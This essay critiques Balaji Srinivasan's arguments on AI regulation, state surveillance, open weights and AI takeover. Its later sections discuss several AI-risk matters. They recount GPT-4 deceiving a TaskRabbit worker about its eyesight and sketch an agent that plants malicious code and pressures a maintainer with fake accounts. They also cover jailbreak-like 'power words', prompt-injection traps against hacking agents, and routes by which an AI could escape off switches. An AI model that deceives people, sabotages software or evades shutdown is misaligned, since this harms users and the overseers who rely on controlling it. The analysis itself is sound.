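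The most persistent accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he said in July that labeling Chinese open models as stolen intellectual property would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. In August he again accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" (Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). In September he criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for seeking relief from antitrust law so that they could slow down jointly, telling them to slow down if they liked but to stop asking for permission to "form a cartel" (Constantin (2026), *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Even Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, said that the two companies'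 proposals risked "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Market Control?*).

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help the ones behind them. He cited the exemptions in California's bills and his support for testing the most advanced models more strictly than the rest. His argument is the stronger one on these proposals, since a rule that burdens only the leading companies is unlikely to protect them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complained that critics said a bill was about "killing open source" even when it put no restrictions on open models in practice.

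Sacks has a better case about the antitrust waiver. Competitors who agree to hold back their best products are acting like a cartel, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had paused for safety or profit. A similar objection applies to a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which Amodei supports. Hassabis has suggested a body like FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Brokerages pay for FINRA, and if the biggest AI companies paid for an AI version and supplied its experts, it would be extremely easy to capture.

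A ban on Chinese open models would most clearly benefit the American laboratories, since it would remove their cheapest competition. When reports of such a ban circulated in summer 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia shared an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it and Anthropic did not, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks. He may be sincere, but here his policy also serves his company's interest, and he can't appeal to an exemption for small firms.

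Those who accuse others of regulatory capture also have interests in AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz, Srinivasan's former firm, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI help fund Leading the Future, a political group that backs the industry. Anthropic has put $20 million into Public First Action, which is on the opposite side (The Digital Speaker's *The AI’s Rulebook Is Up for Sale*). Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some claims about capture and list Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

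A rule isn't necessarily bad just because its supporters would profit from it. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its diners are better off with the rules. Motives matter when you have to take someone's word for something. If Amodei says that AI is dangerous enough to need a gatekeeper, it is reasonable to discount his claim a little and ask people who wouldn't profit from one. But if you can read the rule itself, its effects matter much more than who likes it.

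### Doctors, lawyers and officials

Srinivasan's claim about the professions is more convincing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also expects AI to threaten the interests of lawyers, the healthcare industry, schools and the media, and warns that a central regulator would have to deal with all of them. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay dropped a plan to have an AI coach a defendant in traffic court after state bar officials threatened its founder with prosecution. In 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy with the support of the state's association of social workers, who are paid to provide therapy themselves.

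Neither case is pure protectionism. The Federal Trade Commission later found that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" was as good as a human one, and chatbots can give terrible advice to people in a crisis. Sick or desperate customers will struggle to judge the help they get. But a profession that decides who may compete with it will usually conclude that the public needs protection from new competitors.

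These fights have very little to do with the rules Srinivasan attacked. State licensing laws already protected doctors' incomes, so the American Medical Association did not need a compute threshold to do it. Someone could support safety tests for the largest models and also want to let an AI draft wills. Srinivasan's argument about the professions is a good reason to reform those licensing laws, but it gives almost no support for opposing Biden's order.

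His remark about "useful idiots" is close to what economists call "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, and in Srinivasan's version the officials are the bootleggers. The remark doesn't fit Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, because no industry has to influence anyone.

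In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials who were waiting for safety advocates to hand them power would presumably have encouraged them. The administration changed its mind when Anthropic built a model that was very good at hacking. Advocates had predicted something like this, but their warnings had far less effect on officials than the model did.

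### The Xerox PARC of AI

Srinivasan thinks the companies that lobby for AI rules will lose by them, whereas in the usual account of regulatory capture such companies win. He told Labenz that San Francisco had lobbied for regulation that would "come back and choke it", making the city "the Xerox PARC of AI". Xerox PARC was a California laboratory that developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s, including windows and icons, but Apple and Microsoft made fortunes from them.

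The events of June 2026 support this theory less than they seem to. Two days after Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models, it blocked Anthropic's. But it used export laws that Anthropic had not lobbied for, and the company's annualized revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August. The analogy to Xerox is also a little odd. Xerox lost out because its managers didn't recognize the value of what they had, while Apple, which was nearby and subject to the same laws, did.

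Still, Srinivasan's underlying point is good. A rule protects a company only from competitors who have to obey it. If the strongest competitors are abroad, a company that lobbied for the rule has lobbied to put itself at a disadvantage.

### The three poles

Srinivasan therefore expected Chinese and decentralized technology to "push ahead" while Washington held America back. He divides the world into three poles, which he labels "NYT, CCP, BTC", after The New York Times, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin. The labels stand for American technology under American regulation, Chinese technology under Chinese control, and global technology that neither government controls.

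Srinivasan argued that China could order its people to label data and could put robots on its streets without much local opposition. He said decentralized developers could ignore copyright and train on every film, song and book. He hoped India would host "generic AI" as it had hosted generic drugs, and compared this to Spotify, which was far enough from American courts that the record companies had to negotiate with it.

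Three years later, the strongest public models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Andreessen Horowitz says 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, though the firm has an interest in making the threat from China look serious.

The way China succeeded in AI is also a problem for Srinivasan's argument. He expected its AI to be "ultra centralized", but Chinese companies published their weights for anyone to copy. The American start-ups Cursor and Thinking Machines have both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. China also regulates AI more tightly than the United States does. Since 2023 its companies have in practice needed official approval before offering a chatbot to the public, which is much closer to a software FDA than anything in Biden's order. China's AI industry has done well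 under these rules, which suggests that approval requirements alone are not enough to ruin an AI industry.

The decentralized pole has done worst. Many people run and modify open models, but companies with enormous data centers train the best ones. Amodei argues that open weights only shift power toward whoever has the most chips. Catalini, who is sympathetic to decentralization, thinks in *Intelligence wants to be free* that it will win eventually, but not by imitating the big laboratories' products, just as Linux failed on the desktop and then succeeded in the cloud. That may happen, but it is not what Srinivasan predicted.

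His supporters can reply that the United States never imposed the rules he feared, so nobody has tested his prediction that heavy regulation would make America lose its lead. This is mostly fair, since America keeping its lead without heavy regulation doesn't refute him. But it also means there is very little evidence for the prediction. Srinivasan also predicted that the regulation was coming, and for two and a half years after the interview it mostly didn't.

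His best evidence comes from America's allies. After the June export controls cut foreigners off from Anthropic's model, the British government began studying how much losing access to American AI would hurt the country, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites. Britain also has a £500 million fund to develop its own AI. Customers who fear being cut off will look elsewhere, and Chinese open models offer them a free alternative.

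Srinivasan's argument may soon be tested. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Amodei's new proposal for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. If Congress passes a similar limit and Chinese developers then take the lead, Srinivasan will have a much stronger case.

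## Safety, state control, surveillance and censorship

Unlike most critics of regulatory capture, Srinivasan does not assume that officials would protect the public if companies did not influence them. "They don't care about AI safety," he told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. "What they care about is AI control."

Srinivasan cites the US government's record to argue against letting it regulate AI. He says it helped cause a pandemic and then risked a nuclear war, and that nobody lost a job over either. He also thinks its regulation of nuclear power left the country with the bombs but without the energy. He says a government that gambles with lives like this has no interest in anyone's safety, so people who ask it to make AI safe will get government control without the safety.

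### The government's record

Srinivasan's most serious accusation is that the US government paid for research that produced COVID-19. He first calls this "credibly alleged" and "a reasonable hypothesis". Later in the interview he is less cautious, and describes the American and Chinese governments as "responsible for killing millions of people".

The origin of the COVID-19 virus is still disputed. The United States funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, but the viruses known to have been part of that work were too distantly related to have become the pandemic virus. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June a World Health Organization expert group said the available evidence favored an animal origin, and complained that China had withheld data. So the first premise,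 that the virus came from a laboratory, is perhaps as likely as not to be true, and the further claim that the United States paid for the experiment responsible is less likely.

The charge about Russia is weaker. Arming Ukraine after the 2022 invasion did carry some risk of nuclear war. But Srinivasan says that the United States was already "way into" a hot war with Russia, and American troops were not fighting Russian ones. Biden refused to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine because it might have started such a war, which suggests that his government was not indifferent to the risk.

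Srinivasan's point about punishment is stronger. When he spoke, in December 2023, hardly anyone had been punished for mistakes made before or during the pandemic. In January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth and its former president from federal funding for five years, a very mild penalty if they really contributed to millions of deaths. His complaint about the lack of punishment is in slight tension with his complaint about the FDA, whose officials he thinks are too afraid of blame. But both can be true, because responsibility for a pandemic is spread across so many offices that nobody is held accountable.

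A terrible record on pandemics would not show that the government "doesn't care about safety of anything". Under fairly strict federal rules, US airlines went almost sixteen years, from 2009 to 2025, without a major fatal crash. Srinivasan credits the private sector with the COVID vaccines, and companies did make them, but the government spent more than $10 billion helping to develop them and buying doses in advance. Agencies differ enormously, so it matters which of them a proposed AI agency would resemble. It could resemble Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and publishes much of what it finds.

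Srinivasan calls the US government a "dead God" that "can't even clean the poop off the streets", yet he fears it will strangle the AI industry. He reconciles these views by predicting that it will have "more power over fewer people" as other countries and some American states stop obeying it. This is coherent, because a government too weak to stop a foreign laboratory can still be strong enough to ruin a company in San Francisco.

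### A laboratory in every home

Srinivasan applies the record to the most common argument for limiting compute, that somebody might use a powerful model to engineer a pandemic. He says that asking the US and Chinese governments to prevent that would be "the ultimate fox guarding the henhouse".

The comparison to a fox guarding a henhouse is a poor fit because foxes eat hens on purpose, whereas if the virus did come from a laboratory, it most likely escaped by accident. The natural response to an accident would be independent inspection of the laboratories, which would mean more regulation, applied to the government itself.

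Labenz makes a better objection. He accepts that there is a significant chance of a laboratory leak, but says the opposite of a few government laboratories would be a virus-engineering kit in every home, which nobody would want. He worries that publishing ever more powerful AI models amounts to mailing such kits to eight billion people and hoping for the best.

Srinivasan concedes that one option being bad does not make another good, and says you may have to go down the list to "option G" before you find a decent one. He compares governments to start-ups. Ten founders can pitch a social network in the same words, but one builds Facebook while the others build Friendster. Similarly, he can imagine a highly competent government that strikes the right balance on AI, but "it wouldn't be this government".

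This answer to Labenz is incomplete. It gives a reason not to trust Washington with the job, but Srinivasan never says what option G is. He comes closest when he says that the human immune system is "really, really good" at fighting new viruses because of billions of years of evolution. But his main evidence against the government comes from a new virus that killed millions of people despite their immune systems.

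### China and the three freedoms

Srinivasan also fears what a government could do with AI that it controls. His example is China, whose government, he says, can order its population onto a single app and a digital currency. He says of almost anything that happens in Chinese that "they can see it, and they can coerce it, and they can control it". He expects such complete data to make China's AI both very good and very dangerous.

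Srinivasan opposes state control and argues that people should be free to speak on social networks that no authority can censor, to transact in cryptocurrency, and to compute with open-source AI and no limits on computing power. The freedom to compute supports the other two. Someone who needs permission to run a model needs permission for whatever they write with it, and a government that can freeze their bank account can stop them from renting the computers they need.

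The concern about censorship is plausible. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, Trump signed an order in July 2025 requiring agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but officials have to decide what counts as neutral, and few companies want to lose the government as a customer.

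Open weights help against censorship because people outside the company that made a model can retrain it, which they can't do with a closed model. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model published in January 2025, avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A month later the American company Perplexity released a retrained version that discussed them.

### What facial recognition did to Chinese protests

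It is harder to escape surveillance by downloading something. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), funded by the US Congress, describes Chinese "city brains" that combine many streams of data and that the authorities could use to stop protests before they start. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether one such technology, facial recognition, works.

Researchers matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They found that police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something normally varies), police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. One police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

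To find out whether the purchases worked, the economists could not just compare places with more and less police AI, since the restless places were the ones buying it. They used the weather instead. Some weather makes protests more likely, and nobody in the police chooses it. If the cameras and software deter people, protest-prone weather should produce less protest where the police already have more AI. Roughly, they found that

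effect of protest-prone weather = 0.92 − 0.23 · A

where A is how far the local stock of police AI stands above the average, in standard deviations. At A = 0 the effect is 0.92, and at A = 1 it is 0.69, a quarter lower. In places that had bought many high-resolution cameras as well, the effect fell by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, which suggests that the police systems were doing the work.

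The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The basic estimate just misses the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance, though it meets that standard once the economists account for population. The weather is random, but the amount of AI the police have is not, and MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* notes that the economists acknowledge they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest. The data also stop before modern chatbots, so they don't cover language models, which can read a million people's messages as cameras cannot.

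Companies that won a police contract after a period of unrest had produced about 49 percent more software two years later, including software for ordinary customers, and were three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, spending on repression paid for research. This result should particularly worry Srinivasan, who tends to assume that state control holds back technology.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

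The American case came in February 2026, when the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the military and the intelligence agencies under contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive refused the demand in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, and said that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force the safeguards off. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

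Fortune (2026) reported that Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. The Pentagon applied the label, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether America was racing China only to adopt "the most ghoulish parts of their system".

The Pentagon could also argue that elected leaders and the officials they appoint are supposed to run the armed forces, and most people would be uneasy about a software company deciding which missions may go ahead. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A customer can reasonably refuse to buy on those terms, but that does not by itself justify trying to drive the seller out of other companies' contracts.

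Two courts disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Department of Defense had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, explains that the ruling rested on the First Amendment but left open whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are themselves protected speech. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in a parallel case by two votes to one. The majority said that it was for the president and the secretary of war to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". On October 13 Anthropic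 asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

Much of this seems to fit Srinivasan's thesis. A government demanded that a company remove safeguards, including one that protected citizens from surveillance, and punished it for refusing. The law it threatened to use was the one on which Biden had based his 2023 reporting requirement. The government's conduct is a better example of what Srinivasan fears than anything in Biden's order.

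Still, the officials did this with the government's power as a buyer and a 2018 supply-chain law, so they did not need an AI regulator. The Chinese police likewise bought their cameras. All those contracts could have gone ahead even if no country had ever passed a rule on AI developers.

### Rules that bind the state

Even if governments will use AI to watch people, it does not follow that they should not regulate AI, because some AI regulations restrict governments. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding kidnapping victims and preventing terrorist attacks. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The act also bans anyone from building facial-recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet.

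In contrast, China's internet regulator issued draft rules on facial recognition in August 2023 that would limit businesses but let the security forces identify people without needing permission (Laursen, *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*). Both texts are "AI regulation", but a person who fears surveillance should support one and oppose the other.

Srinivasan could reply that a state will not enforce rules against itself. He told Labenz that a policy binds only the people whom somebody with guns will make obey it, and here the state has the guns. The European act partly supports him, since it exempts national security and gives the police fairly broad exceptions. But courts do sometimes stop governments, as the California judge did, and they can only apply existing law. Amodei notes that US agencies may legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web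 browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful use" would include that, so someone who shares Srinivasan's fear has a strong reason to want Congress to ban it.

### Open weights as a safeguard

Srinivasan would rather rely on technology, above all open weights and many competing AIs, than on law. In what he calls a polytheistic model, each civilization, and eventually each community, has its own AI "god", and none rules the others. He says that "if everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage".

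That is plausible for persuasion and business, but less so where attacking is easier than defending. If everyone can design a virus, the designs do not cancel out. Labenz says that most people who worry about AI safety would admit that Llama 2, the open model Meta released in 2023, had been good for safety research, but that they fear later models will be so powerful that the consequences of releasing them will be very hard to predict.

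Open weights also don't keep AI from the state. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta's license forbade military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, though with serious consequences for the company, because it controlled the only copies of Claude. If the weights had been public, the refusal would have been meaningless, because officials could have removed the safeguards themselves. Even with closed weights, the refusal protects Americans less than Anthropic might hope, because the Pentagon can find other suppliers.

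Srinivasan's second reason for thinking open weights are safe is his conjecture that some inputs can break a model, much as optical illusions fool the eye. These "power words" would shut the AI down. As an example, Labenz cites a strategy that researchers at FAR AI, a safety group, helped find, which beats a superhuman Go program but would lose to a competent human.

No developer has yet built a model that resists every such attack, so the conjecture may well be right. But the inputs people find most often are jailbreaks. People searching for a word that might stop a dangerous AI will also find many that cause a safe model to behave dangerously.

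The idea works rather well in one setting, which is defending computers against AI agents that break into them. Such an agent has to read what it finds, so a defender can leave text to trap it. In 2024 Dario Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called Mantis that plants these traps, and reported that it defeated AI attackers in more than 95 percent of tests. This is useful security, but it shouldn't be called an off switch, because attackers will learn to filter the text and defenders will write better traps in response.

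### Who holds the off switch

Srinivasan sees a real off switch in the updates that Apple and Google can push to their devices. He thinks "a few executives coordinating" could almost certainly use them to kill a rogue AI.

Srinivasan's main reassurance, that AI can be switched off, conflicts with nearly everything else he wants. If a few executives can delete a program from a billion devices, they can also delete one the government dislikes, and the government can pressure them as it pressured Anthropic. Decentralized AI is meant to make that impossible, so the more it succeeds, the weaker his reassurance becomes. He names Bitcoin as the existing system that comes closest to having no off switch, and he regards it as a triumph.

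Srinivasan sees cryptography as a partial solution. He expects robots and drones to accept commands only from whoever holds their private keys, which are secret numbers used to prove control. Then no single AI could seize them all, and there would be millions of small off switches instead of one big one. This deals with an AI that nobody wants running, as long as the keys aren't stolen and the software is secure, but it doesn't stop an owner who uses the machines to do harm.

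### Drones or humans

Srinivasan's fallback argument is that an AI is only a pattern in some chips and needs a body to kill anyone. He repeatedly asks Labenz, "what's the actuator?" He sees two possibilities, a drone that the AI controls or a human whom it has persuaded to kill.

Srinivasan argues that drones would obey an AI, but there are far too few of them, and humans have interests of their own. A boss and one employee can each win or lose, which gives four possible outcomes, and with n people there are 2ⁿ. Any follower may decide that obeying is no longer in their interest, so an AI with a thousand followers could be betrayed by any one of them. If it did hold them together, the group would look like a cult or a terrorist cell, which he says "we know how to deal with".

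Labenz answers that humans drove most extinct species out of existence by taking over their habitats, not by hunting them down. AIs might similarly come to run production among themselves until people no longer had a place in it. Srinivasan agrees that something like this will happen to a lot of jobs, but he treats it as part of the "normal world" of economic disruption. He does so too quickly, because farm workers who lost their jobs to tractors could move to factories that still needed workers, while Labenz is describing an economy that doesn't need anyone.

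The premise also leaves out harm done through computers that already run equipment and services. Srinivasan mentions Stuxnet several times as the sort of virus an AI would have to become. Stuxnet wrecked around a thousand Iranian centrifuges without drones or human converts. In 2024 a ransomware attack on a London pathology company delayed blood tests, and a hospital trust later named the delay as a factor in a patient's death. Humans launched both attacks, but the software did the damage through ordinary machines.

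An AI also doesn't have to hypnotize people or draw them into a cult to use them. People do small jobs for strangers on the internet every day, and very few ask what the job is for. In 2023, in a test before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

When Srinivasan gave the interview, he could fairly say that a human was still typing the instructions. Agents now carry out long tasks alone. If an agent with internet access slipped malicious code into a widely used program, using fake accounts to press the program's maintainer to accept it, it would need no robots. The only human it would have to persuade is the maintainer, who wouldn't know what was going on.

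Srinivasan's point about survival is more convincing. Data centers still need people to supply power and replace broken chips, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. But an AI could do a great deal of damage before it stopped.
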